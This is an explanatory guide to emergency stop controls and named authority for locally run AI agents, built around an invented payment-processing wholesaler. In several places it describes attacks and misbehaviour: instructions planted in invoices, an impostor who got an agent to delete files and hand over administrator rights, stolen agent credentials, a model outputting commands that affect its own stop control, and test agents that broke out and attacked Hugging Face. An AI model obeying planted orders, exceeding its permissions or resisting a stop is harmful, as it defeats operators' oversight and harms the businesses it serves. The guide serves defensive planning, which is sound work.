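# Emergency controls for locally run AI models: who may halt, suspend, freeze, disconnect or prohibit

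## The parts of a locally run AI system and the five ways to stop it

An organisation that runs an AI model on its own hardware has five emergency controls: it can halt the model, suspend the model's access to tools, freeze decisions before they take effect, disconnect the network or the power, or prohibit use. Many businesses never need to think about most of these because they use a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude) over the internet, and the company that hosts it can cut off a customer or withdraw the model. A business that runs the model on its own machines has no such host, so its staff have to stop the model themselves, using only the controls they set up beforehand.

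### What "locally run" changes

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it generates output. A locally run model's weights are stored on hardware the operator controls, so no outside provider can switch it off. The operator is the organisation or person that runs the model and is responsible for its use.

Operators often start from an open-weight model, which *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines as one whose weights anybody can freely download. A firm that rents access to such a model on somebody else's servers is not running it locally. A bank that trains and runs its own model in its basement is, even though the model's weights are not open. A model on a rented cloud machine also doesn't count as locally run, because the cloud provider can turn the machine off, but the tenant has nearly all the same work to do as a local operator.

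A developer that hosts its own model can monitor how customers use it, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that the developer loses all of these controls over a copy once somebody has downloaded it. The literature on open weights mostly treats this loss as a problem of misuse by strangers, but it also affects honest operators, who become responsible for these controls and receive no tools for them with the download.

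Developers of open-weight models also cannot monitor deployments or trace misuse to a source, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), so an operator cannot count on the developer to report that a copy has gone wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a host can roll out a fix to every customer at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has no guarantee that anyone will adopt an update. A known flaw therefore stays in the operator's copy until the operator replaces that copy.

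An operator that stops its own copy of a model does not affect the others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports more than 3 million downloads a month of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI cannot reverse the release. A single firm can also have the same file on a backup, a test machine and somebody's laptop, and all of those copies can still be loaded after the firm stops the model in production.

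### Systems that are only half local

Many systems that look local run partly on a provider's hardware. The agent program, the ordinary software that sends the model its inputs and carries out the actions specified in its output, may run on an office server while the model runs in the provider's data centre. Whoever runs the server then controls the agent program, and the provider controls the model.

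In *The Law of Stop*, a law article on interrupting AI agents, Perez (2026) lists at least six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the agent program, the servers that run the model, the processors they run on, and the power supply. In a typical commercial deployment, these belong to different firms. If the provider stops the model from answering, the agent program keeps running, and tool requests it has already sent are still in progress. The model continues to serve other users when one customer shuts down its agent program.

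The provider can also withdraw its half of the system without the customer's consent. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. After the withdrawal, calls to either model from an agent program built on it would have failed.

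If the operator runs everything itself, nearly everything on Perez's list falls to that operator. His central complaint about AI agents, that no single party can stop the whole system, applies much less to a local operator, at least within its own premises. But if the operator fails to stop something, there is no second company to do it.

Security specialists think well of running AI locally. In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents that included a four-level scale of network restriction. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that the top level is a locally hosted model with no external network access. An agent that has to pay bills cannot run at that level because it needs to connect to outside services.

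### One invoice, from weights to bank

This example and its figures are invented. A wholesaler runs an open-weight model on two of its own servers, and each server can answer requests without the other. The model runs as an agent that reads supplier invoices, can edit the suppliers' bank details, and queues payments. It handles 120 invoices an hour, averaging £1,500 each. The company's older payment software, on a separate machine, sends the queued payments to the bank in a batch every 30 minutes. One engineer is on call at night.

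That comes to an invoice every 30 seconds, £180,000 an hour, and 60 payments worth £90,000 in a normal batch.

Six national cyber security agencies would probably tell the wholesaler not to do this. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends using AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The example is still useful because businesses will do this, or something close to it, anyway.

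An invoice for £1,500 arrives from a supplier of cardboard boxes. The agent program adds its standing instructions to the invoice text and sends both to the inference server, the software that loads the weights and produces the model's output. The weights are a large file that does nothing on its own. The inference server returns text with requests to change the supplier's account number to the one on the invoice and to queue a £1,500 payment.

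Perez writes that "a model asked to send an email emits a request and nothing more." The model's output moves no money and changes no record until the agent program executes it.

The agent program does so through tools, which are anything it can act through, such as email, a database, a shell (a command line that runs other programs) or a payment system. To use a tool, the program usually needs a credential, which is a password, key, token or open session that the tool accepts as proof of permission. The wholesaler's program uses one credential to overwrite the account number in the supplier database and another to add a line to the payment queue. That queue is a decision queue, where decisions wait before they take effect. On the half hour, the payment software sends the batch to the bank, an outside system that the wholesaler does not run and cannot stop.

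In-flight work is the requests, jobs and messages that the system has already sent and that continue after the model stops. Gulf News warns that stopping a hypothetical payment agent may not cancel an instruction it has already sent, and that the business then has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. In the wholesaler's case, a stop at 2.29 a.m. leaves almost a full batch in the queue, and the payment software will send it a minute later.

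A model can write that it refuses to stop, but the refusal is only text, and text doesn't execute anything by itself. The agent program is conventional software and can be stopped by conventional means, whatever the model writes. Perez adds that this depends on what the program has permission to do. If the wholesaler's agent program has a shell with administrator rights on the machine where the stop control sits, the model can output a command that affects the stop control, and the program will run it.

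Credentials deserve the same suspicion, because attackers can misuse or steal them. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate includes a scenario close to the wholesaler's, in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. The guidance also warns that attackers can steal an agent's keys. Someone who stole the key to the wholesaler's payment queue could still use it after the wholesaler stopped both the model and the agent program.

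If each part of the system has its own machine, staff can stop one and keep the others for inspection. The NCSC recommends separating the agent program, its supporting infrastructure and the inference service where possible, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports.

### The five controls

Each control acts at a different point on the path from the model's weights to the bank. The speeds below are rough judgements and apply only if someone prepared the control in advance and can reach it.

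| Control | What it stops | What it leaves running | Typical speed | Scope | Who can usually use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | The model's output, by stopping the inference server, the agent program or both | In-flight work, other copies, and whichever of the two programs nobody stopped | Seconds after login | One model or agent program, on every machine that runs it | An engineer with administrator access |
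| Tool suspension | Some or all of the agent program's tools | The model, which may keep asking; any tool left open; changes already made | Seconds to minutes, longer if an old session stays valid | One tool, several or all | Whoever manages the credentials or the system behind the tool |
| Decision freeze | Decisions already made, by holding them so that they do not take effect | The model and agent program, with new decisions piling up behind the hold | Seconds, but only before release | One decision queue | Business staff who control release, such as finance |
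| Disconnection | Whatever depends on the network, machine or power that somebody cuts | Everything beyond the cut, including outside systems | Seconds by remote switch; by hand, as long as the journey takes | A link, a machine or a building, along with anything else that shares it | Network or facilities staff |
| Prohibition | Permission to run a model, or to use it for some purpose, until somebody lifts the order | Every running copy, until people act on the order | Minutes to issue, hours or days to reach everyone | A team, a company or, where the law imposes it, a market | Senior management; sometimes a public authority |

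Halting, tool suspension and disconnection all act at one or more of Perez's six sites, but a decision freeze does not. Perez puts pending actions in the "blind spot of stop" because they continue whichever site somebody halts. But a pending action often waits in a queue that the operator owns. The wholesaler's queue holds between nothing and £90,000, depending on the minute, and freezing it is the only control that stops the money while everything else keeps running. Once the bank has the batch, none of the five controls can bring it back.

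Unlike the other four methods, prohibition acts on people. An order that nobody may use the model for payments changes nothing on either server until someone carries it out. Prohibition is useful because it lasts, whereas a halt ends when an engineer or an automatic restart script starts the software again.

The controls overlap, and one is seldom enough in a real incident. The NCSC advises that an operator should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, and Turner notes its warning that this may require more than stopping the AI process itself.

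Any of these controls can break. One that fails closed blocks activity by default when it is unavailable. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes Control Room, a system of this kind that OpenAI announced in November 2026 for its own research computers. If Control Room goes down, model output stops. Every job has an identifying number, and before the inference engine answers a request, it checks with a central service whether that job may still run. When a person or a monitoring system marks the job as stopped, the engine refuses its next request, but the job's own code keeps running and can keep sending requests. The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the engines store recent permissions to cope with the volume of traffic.

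The wholesaler's agent processes one invoice, perhaps two, in 35 seconds, so a stop control that takes that long is fast enough. A downloaded model, however, comes with no such control. An operator can build a small version by making the inference server ask permission before each answer, but must then choose what the server does when the permission service crashes. If the server fails closed, it stops answering and suppliers wait for their money. If it fails open, the agent keeps paying invoices without a working stop control. Failing closed seems better for payments, where a late one usually requires only an apology, though a hospital might choose differently.

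### Cutting the power and stopping in order

The vocabulary engineers use for stopping machinery is useful here. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into categories. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* explains the two that matter most. A category 0 stop is uncontrolled and removes power immediately, like pulling a plug. In a category 1 stop, the machine keeps its power while it brakes under control, then loses it. In a category 2 stop, which Kollmorgen's *stop and emergency stop function* describes, the machine stops under control and the power stays on.

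The difference in timing can be very small. In ABB's *Product manual* for its IRC5 robot controller, a category 0 stop removes power from the drive units at once, while a category 1 stop first uses the motors to bring the robot to rest and removes power after about one second. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* bases the choice of category on the machine's risk assessment and functional requirements, which seems right for software too.

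Cutting power to the wholesaler's servers is roughly a category 0 stop. The agent program stops between instructions, so it may have changed a supplier's account number without yet recording which invoice prompted the change. Perez points out that a power cut can also destroy or corrupt the logs that investigators need. In a controlled stop, the agent program would stop taking new invoices, deal with the current one, write its log, close its sessions and exit.

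An orderly stop can either finish the current task or abandon it. If the agent is processing a fraudulent invoice, finishing the task completes the fraud, so an emergency version should abandon the task and record that it did. An orderly stop is also slower than pulling the plug, and it relies on the agent program to carry it out. If somebody has tampered with that program, pulling the plug is safer, even though it loses the logs.

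A saw without power stops cutting once its blade stops turning, but an AI system's effects outside the building can continue after its servers are shut down. The wholesaler's batch still leaves on the half hour with both AI servers off, because the payment software runs elsewhere.

A second standard, ISO 13850, covers the emergency stop function. It requires that a single human action trigger the stop and that the stop override the machine's other functions. Few AI installations come close to meeting these requirements. The wholesaler's engineer has to wake up, find a laptop, log in to the company network, pass a second identity check and then stop the software on two separate servers, and she must know to stop both.

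The person who operates a control also needs the authority to use it. A named holder is the identified person, with a deputy, who has both the authority and the technical means to use a given control. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that when AI comes inside another company's software, it is unclear whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer has the authority to stop it. A local operator has no vendor involved, but it may still be unclear who has that authority. The wholesaler's engineer can reach both servers at night, but she has no deputy, and the people who can hold a payment batch work in finance and went home at six.

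## Naming who may use each control

Companies tend to discover during an incident that nobody on duty is allowed to use the control they need, as the wholesaler would at night. They can find this out earlier by naming a person for each of the five controls and checking what that person can actually do.

Perez offers four questions that help in naming who may use each control. For any machine, he asks what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts. He wrote the questions for lawmakers, but a single company can answer them too.

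### Four questions at one company

The description of what each person can stop includes how quickly the stop takes effect and what harm the stop itself can cause. The engineer can stop the model soon after she logs in, and the finance department can hold a batch any time before it goes out on the half hour.

Permission to use a control is separate from the ability to use it. The engineer probably has administrator rights on the payment machine, so she could hold the batch, but company rules keep her away from payments. The rule is sensible because an employee who controls both the computers and the money can steal and hide the theft. The head of finance may hold any payment, but she has no login for the network equipment and doesn't know which cable also serves the warehouse. Perez's question about authority also covers whose objections the person with authority may ignore. If the sales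 director wants a favourite supplier paid tonight, the engineer needs to know whether he can overrule her.

In discussing evidence, Perez recalls a 2014 leak at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, which killed four workers. Control room staff received several alarms but attributed them to a common, long-standing fault. The wholesaler's engineer could make the same mistake. Twenty changed account numbers at 2 a.m. might be fraud, or an update that the finance team scheduled without telling IT. A written trigger lets her act without understanding supplier payments. If the company normally sees two changes of bank details a week, it can instruct her to stop the agent when there are three in an hour.

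The person who knows most about a problem may not hold any of the controls. Suppose the cardboard supplier rings to ask why its money hasn't arrived. The accounts clerk who takes the call now has better evidence of fraud than anyone in IT, but no authority to stop anything. Perez complains that AI laws rely on the regulated firm for nearly all their information and leave bystanders out. A company can make the same mistake if it doesn't give its clerks someone to ring when they suspect a problem.

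The five controls fall to different people because they require different kinds of access, knowledge and authority. Halting the model and suspending its tools take technical access. Freezing payments takes authority over money and some idea of which suppliers can wait. Whoever disconnects a network has to know what else is on it, and a prohibition has to come from someone the whole staff will obey. Dividing the controls means spending time on phone calls, so the company has to decide beforehand who will use each one.

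### What 1,400 incidents show

Perez also looked for evidence of how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He took 1,480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and set aside 80 to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then coded the other 1,400 without access to each other's answers. He dropped 187 in which the AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

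In 972 of these, about 80%, the system was not stopped. Under the coding rules, a company's withdrawal of a system after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. For example, a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall in 2016, and the case counts as unstopped although the mall docked its robots within days.

Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system. The rest came from companies, infrastructure providers, government agencies and courts.

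Perez then asked what could have stopped the other 972. In 340 cases, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible, but either the technical means or the legal authority to use or compel it was missing. Which one was missing depended heavily on the kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technical means missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
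| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

The missing element also depended on how independently the system acted. It was authority in 87% of cases with non-agentic systems, but in only 14% of cases with agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision.

The wholesaler's agent threatens economic harm, which suggests that authority is the weak point, but it also acts on its own, which suggests that the weak point is the technical means. We can't tell from the case counts which it is, because they include few systems like this one. Of the 30 agentic cases that lacked technical means, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and 6 involved software agents.

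"Authority" also means something different in the study. One of Perez's examples is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Neither the courts that heard challenges to it nor any other body halted it. A wholesaler can switch off its own servers without a court's permission. Its situation is closer to the 340 cases in which a stop was available but nobody used it, which is what naming a holder is meant to prevent.

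The study has other limits, most of which Perez acknowledges. The database records reported harms and rarely includes cases where a stop prevented harm, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how often organisations fail to stop their AI. The two models' answers matched in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases where the answers matched and changed five. He has no agreement figure for the split between authority and technical means. By convention, he also coded harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as missing authority, which raises the figures in the first three rows of the table. The split is therefore much less reliable than the finding that most of these systems kept running.

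### Do organisations know who can stop their AI?

ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure IT systems, polled more than 3,400 of them for its *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026), and 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% believed they could do it within an hour, in which time the wholesaler's agent can queue £180,000 of payments.

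Only 20% of respondents reported any process for shutting down or overriding AI (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Adoption Outpaces Safety Policies, Leaving Organizations Exposed to Cyber Risk*), and a further 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented one (IDM, *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*, 2026). According to *The AI incident response plan most organisations still don’t have* (Norton, 2026), 12% said their organisations regularly test such procedures. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in September that 71% of organisations had not run an AI incident exercise.

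These figures cover speed and procedure, not how many organisations have named a person. ISACA connects the two in a newsletter, warning that an organisation is weaker than it looks on paper if it can't quickly answer who can halt an AI process, when, and how fast. IDM reports that half the poll's respondents in Oceania said boards and executives are ultimately accountable for harm done by AI. That may be right, but a board can't operate the controls on an inference server during an overnight emergency.

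The poll should be treated with some caution. ISACA sells training and certificates in this field, and a privacy officer who doesn't know how fast a system could be stopped may work with engineers who do. The poll is better evidence that respondents lack this knowledge than that their organizations can't stop a system quickly, though not knowing also delays the response in an emergency.

### Who may stop, and who may only ask

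Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, which is the widest possible rule. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. As Perez recounts from press reports, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on. Nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee did at 5.21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

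The button worked, and every rider had permission to use it. But when anyone may act, each person can assume somebody else will. The case is unusual, since Perez also cites research that found at least one bystander stepped in at nine out of ten public conflicts. Reminders may also help. The transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. One case before the campaign and one after can't prove that it worked.

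Letting more people use a control also leads to false stops. Greater Anglia, a British train operator, counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Washington's transit authority once did not advertise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

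An abrupt stop at a refinery can release the gas or heat that the process holds in, so a refinery's emergency stop can't work like an escalator's. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California gave every refinery employee the power to recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and gave the qualified operator in charge of the unit the power to order it. This gives people who see a danger a formal way to report it without letting them operate equipment they don't understand.

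A right to recommend a control is useful only if someone responds. In 2013, smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park station and passengers pulled the alarm. Nobody told them that it had got through, and about thirteen people, some of them children, climbed out onto the track. The wholesaler's clerk also needs an answer by a set deadline. If no holder answers within, for example, five minutes, she should be able to freeze the batch herself.

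She can safely have that power because an unnecessary one-hour freeze only annoys some suppliers, whereas cutting the wrong network link stops the warehouse. The wholesaler should therefore let almost anyone on duty hold a payment batch, let engineers halt the model, and reserve disconnection for people who know the building's wiring. Permission to lift a stop should stay narrow for all five controls, because a clerk who releases a batch by mistake may send £90,000 to a thief.

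### The scapegoat objection

A person named as responsible for a control may be blamed for a fraud they never had a real chance to prevent. Perez cites Elish and Hwang's 2015 paper on automated aviation, which calls someone who takes the blame without holding the controls a "liability sponge". He also cites Ben Green, who studied 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they lend the algorithms legitimacy by relying on a check that people cannot perform. Attention fades when people watch a process that rarely needs them, and they often defer to a machine even when it is wrong.

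*AI control gap widens as enterprise deployment scales* (Davison, 2026) reports a similar complaint from executives. In an IBM survey of 2,000 senior technology executives, two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they answer for AI systems they do not fully control. IBM has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells software for governing AI, but the complaint is believable.

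The objection is a good one if the company does nothing more than name someone. But if no one is named, whoever was on shift gets blamed, and that person has even less power to act. A company that names a holder owes that person something in return.

The on-call engineer must be able to log in from home, reach every server that runs the model, and stop the model without asking anyone. If she needs a manager's approval first, the manager actually holds the control and should be on call instead.

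She also needs practice. Perez notes that airline pilots must abandon a landing and climb away if the approach is unstable. They have the authority, the controls and a clear duty to do so, but they do it in only about 3% of such approaches. Aviation has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. A wholesaler could similarly add an alarm for changed bank details, and have the engineer practice stopping the real system a few times a year before having to do it during a fraud.

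The holder of a control needs a deputy because people sleep, fall ill and resign. The deputy should have a separate login and the same practice using the control. Leaving the holder's password in an envelope is a poor substitute, since nobody will find out that the password has changed until they try it.

Finally, the company has to protect people who raise a false alarm in good faith. Suppose a needless freeze costs the wholesaler £500 (another invented figure) in staff time and apologies. If a freeze would save an entire £90,000 batch, freezing is worthwhile once the chance of fraud exceeds 500 ÷ 90,000, or about 1 in 180. If only one £1,500 payment looks wrong, the threshold rises to 1 in 3. At odds of 1 in 180, nearly every sensible freeze will turn out to have been unnecessary. If the engineer's manager tells her off each time, she will learn to wait until she is sure, by which time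 the money will have reached the bank.

A wholesaler's night engineer can't count on the law to protect her from retaliation for using an emergency control. California and Connecticut forbid retaliation against safety staff who report catastrophic risks, but those rules cover only developers of the most advanced models. Her company has to promise the protection itself. London's railway byelaws suggest a fair standard. They punish people who use an emergency system "without reasonable cause", so a passenger who smelled smoke and mistakenly thought there was a fire would not be punished.

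### What the EU AI Act adds

The law will require some operators to name people once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply. Under Article 26(2), the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider, roughly the firm that develops the system or puts its name on it, must build the system so that a human overseer can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, and so that it halts in a safe state.

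Perez points out that the Act does not settle who may order a halt, on what evidence, or what happens if the stop fails or was a mistake. An operator can comply with both articles and still have engineers who don't know whether they are allowed to halt the system.

A local operator may have both sets of duties. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that adapts an open-weight model to sort emergency patients could therefore have to build the stop as well as staff it. An agent that pays for cardboard boxes probably isn't high-risk, so the wholesaler would name holders out of prudence. Turner reports that the NCSC's advice also favours named individuals or groups for higher-risk uses.

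### Checking who gave the order

An attacker can gain from faking a stop order. Perez takes his example from *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 paper by Natalie Shapira and colleagues. A stranger changed his display name to match that of an AI agent's owner and gave the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges. It had relied mainly on the name and the tone of the conversation, and did not check his identity further.

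The agent program had no reliable way to identify who was giving the order, and it put no limit on what a stop order could include. Stopping an agent doesn't require deleting its files or giving away its privileges. If the authority to stop an agent covers nothing else, an impostor can cause some downtime but can't destroy the evidence or take over the system.

Stop orders shouldn't pass through the model. The wholesaler's model reads invoices, and a supplier could write on one that the head of finance has ordered the agent to stop, or that she has cancelled yesterday's stop. Perez argues that the check on an order and the means of carrying it out should both work independently of the agent. The wholesaler can do this with an ordinary login. The engineer logs in to the server under her own name, and the server checks who she is and what she may do before it accepts the command.

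Shared passwords defeat the purpose of naming who may use each control. If four people use one administrator account, the server log may not show which of them acted. Perez notes a similar problem with escalators, where it may be impossible to trace who stopped one if everyone present could have done so.

Orders between people need checking too. Suppose someone rings the engineer at 2 a.m., claims to be the head of finance, and tells her to hold a payment batch. She could hang up and call back on the number in the company's printed list, which takes about a minute. If the batch will leave before she can do that, she should hold it first and call back afterwards, because she can undo a false freeze in the morning. She should never release a batch before calling back, because a thief may fake the order to get a payment through.

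### The wholesaler's authority table

The completed table below uses invented names. It lists a holder and a deputy for each control, as well as who may lift the stop. Companies easily forget to decide who may lift it until someone wants to use the system again.

| Control | Holder | Deputy | Whom to tell at once | Who may lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Dawn Pickering, on-call engineer | Gareth Moss, IT manager | Anita Shah, head of finance | Moss, once Shah agrees |
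| Tool suspension | Gareth Moss | Dawn Pickering | Colin Reeve, payments supervisor | Shah for the payment and supplier tools; Moss for the rest |
| Decision freeze | Anita Shah | Colin Reeve by day; at night Pickering, then Joe Tully, night warehouse supervisor | Moss, and the bank if a batch has already gone | Shah or Reeve |
| Disconnection | Gareth Moss | Joe Tully, at the server-room switch | Pickering and the warehouse shift | Moss, in person |
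| Prohibition | Helen Brandt, managing director | Anita Shah | Moss and Pickering, who carry it out, then all staff | Brandt, in writing |

The biggest change, in the third row, is that Pickering can now hold a batch, but only at night. The payment software gives her and Tully a permission that lets them block a batch but not release, edit or add to one. The engineers still cannot move money, which was the point of the old rule, but they no longer have to wake someone in finance before the half hour to hold a batch.

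Tully knows nothing about AI, but he is on the list because he is awake and in the building when nobody in IT is. If Pickering sleeps through her phone ringing, he can hold the batch and switch off both servers. This is crude and may damage the logs, but it is far better than waiting for the day shift.

A stop remains in force until someone listed in the last column lifts it. The sales director isn't in the table, so he can't overrule Pickering, though he can call Shah and argue for his supplier.

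The company can test the table by crossing out two names at a time. Without Pickering and Moss, nobody can halt the model in an orderly way, and only Tully's switch remains. Brandt might accept that for one night but not for a fortnight in August, so Moss shouldn't go on holiday until another engineer has a login and some practice. Somebody also has to update the table whenever someone leaves. The company should keep paper copies by the server-room door and in Pickering's bag, since a disconnection may take down its internal website.

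### A one-person operator

A bookkeeper who works alone and runs a similar agent on one computer at home has full authority over it and full access to it, so there is no mismatch between the two. But she has nobody to step in when she is ill or on a train, or to stop her from restarting the agent too soon when a client is waiting.

| Control | What she does | Who acts if she can't | Whom to tell | When she may lift it |
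|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Stops the inference server and the agent program | A timer, which stops both at 6 p.m. | Clients whose work will be late | The next morning, after reading the log |
| Tool suspension | Revokes the agent's keys from her phone | Each client, for the client's own accounts | Clients whose accounts the tool can reach | Once she knows what the agent did with the tool |
| Decision freeze | Holds queued payments in online banking | The client, who can also log in to the bank | The client and, if money has gone, the bank | After checking each payment against its invoice |
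| Disconnection | Switches the computer off at the wall | A neighbour with a key | Nobody; the neighbour tells her | In person, after finding the cause |
| Prohibition | Writes down the date, the use and the reason, and moves the weights to a drive in a drawer | Nobody | Clients who know that she uses the agent | After a night's sleep and a second opinion |

The neighbour has no password but doesn't need one. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent overheats a connected oven while the only person at home is a child without an account. For such equipment, he proposes a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use. An inexpensive label on the bookkeeper's plug, stating which computer it powers and that it is safe to pull, serves the same purpose.

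The timer borrows from more ambitious proposals, described by Perez, for computer chips that stop working unless someone regularly renews their authorisation. The bookkeeper can get much of the benefit from a scheduled task that shuts the agent down every evening, as long as the agent has no permission to change the schedule. The schedule also limits the agent to hours when she is there to watch it, which the NCSC suggests as a starting point for organisations new to autonomous agents. She has to restart the agent each morning, which is a small nuisance, but if she goes into hospital during the day, it stops at six that evening.

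## Choosing a control by speed, scope and side effects

Someone who finds a fault in a running AI system usually has several controls available and little time to choose one. The choice depends on how fast the harm is growing, which controls can stop it, and what else each control would disrupt.

### Estimating the harm before a stop

A short formula gives a rough estimate:

harm before the stop = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act) + in-flight work

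Suppose a forger gets 10% of the wholesaler's invoices paid into a false account. At 120 invoices an hour and £1,500 each, the agent queues a false payment every five minutes, or £300 a minute. (These figures are invented too.) After 15 minutes, the third changed account number sets off an alarm. Dawn Pickering, the on-call engineer, spends the next half-hour phoning to find out whether finance scheduled the changes and whether she may stop the agent. Once somebody agrees, she needs five minutes to log in and halt the model on both servers.

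| Stage | Pickering has to ask permission | Pickering already has authority |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 15 minutes, £4,500 | 15 minutes, £4,500 |
| Decide | 30 minutes, £9,000 | 2 minutes, £600 |
| Act | 5 minutes, £1,500 | 5 minutes, £1,500 |
| Total | 50 minutes, £15,000 | 22 minutes, £6,600 |

Deciding what to do accounts for 60% of the loss in the slower response. A sentence in Pickering's instructions saves £8,400, while a better stop switch could save at most £1,500. Pickering still needs the two minutes to check the alarm against finance's list of scheduled changes.

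The table treats a payment as lost once the agent queues it, though finance may recover some of the money by holding the batch. Work in progress when the servers stop adds little to the loss here, because only an invoice or two is on its way to the queue. It would matter far more for an agent that hands 10,000 customer emails to a mail server in one job, because halting the model a second later would not recall any of them.

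The formula also assumes that harm builds up steadily, but an agent that deletes a database does all its damage at once. Perez describes a hypothetical agent that sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. No emergency control is fast enough to prevent such losses, so the operator has to deny the agent permission for these actions or require approval for each one. By contrast, a model that writes slightly misleading product descriptions does so little harm per hour that staff have time to discuss what to do.

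### Four questions for choosing a control

The person on duty can work through four questions in order:

1. What is at risk, and by what route? Money leaving through the payment queue needs a different control from customer data leaving through the network.
2. Which control reaches that route? Halting the model does nothing about a payment that is already in the queue.
3. What else would the control break? The same network cable may serve the warehouse.
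4. Can staff undo the harm, and can they undo the stop? If they can reverse the stop but not the harm, they should stop first and investigate afterwards.

The answers for the wholesaler might look like this.

| What staff notice | First control | What else it breaks | Undoing the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier asks about a changed account number | Decision freeze, for that supplier only | One supplier waits | Takes a minute |
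| Account numbers change in bulk | Decision freeze on the whole batch, then a halt | Every supplier waits | Easy, but a backlog builds up |
| Payments enter the queue while the agent program is off | Decision freeze and tool suspension, because somebody may have stolen the key | Any other software that uses the same key | Needs a new key |
| The agent program runs commands that nobody recognises | Disconnection of the AI servers | Anything else on that link | Slow, because someone has to inspect the servers first |
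| The model gives staff bad advice about tax | Prohibition of that use | Staff look up the answer themselves | Needs a new order |

Staff should start with the narrowest control when they know how the harm is happening and it is slow or reversible. A narrow control disrupts little if the alarm is false, but it may fail to stop the harm. Perez notes that an agent program that loses one tool may retry, switch to another tool or send the task through a different channel. Someone also has to build the narrow control beforehand. Anthropic lacked one in June, so it withdrew its two models from everyone.

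Using several controls at once is better when nobody knows the route, or when the harm is irreversible and close. In the bulk case, Pickering needs both a halt, which prevents new false payments, and a freeze, which holds the ones already queued. The order matters when time is short. At 2.25 a.m., with a batch due at 2.30, she should freeze the batch first, because it may otherwise leave with up to £9,000 of false payments in it while she is halting the model. Any false payment the agent makes after the freeze but before she halts the model will be held in the queue.

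After a broad stop, staff can restore the harmless parts one at a time. OpenAI did this when agents in one of its tests broke out and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first paused its most advanced models in every research run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then examined each workload separately. Some resumed under the new controls and others needed more changes. The wholesaler could likewise let the agent read invoices again before letting it pay them.

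### How a chemical plant shuts down

Stopping a system can itself cause harm. An escalator that stops abruptly can throw its riders, so for ordinary halts engineers use a "glide stop", which brings the steps to a gentle stop within about a metre and a half on Washington's system.

The danger is much greater in a process plant such as a refinery, where a sudden loss of power can start a runaway reaction. Perez explains that engineers therefore plan the order of a shutdown in advance and build several layers of protection. First, control-room staff respond to an alarm. If their response fails, a separate system of sensors and valves shuts the process down once a measurement such as pressure crosses a set threshold. Relief valves and physical containment back up that system. The automatic system is often designed to fail closed, so that a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards shutdown.

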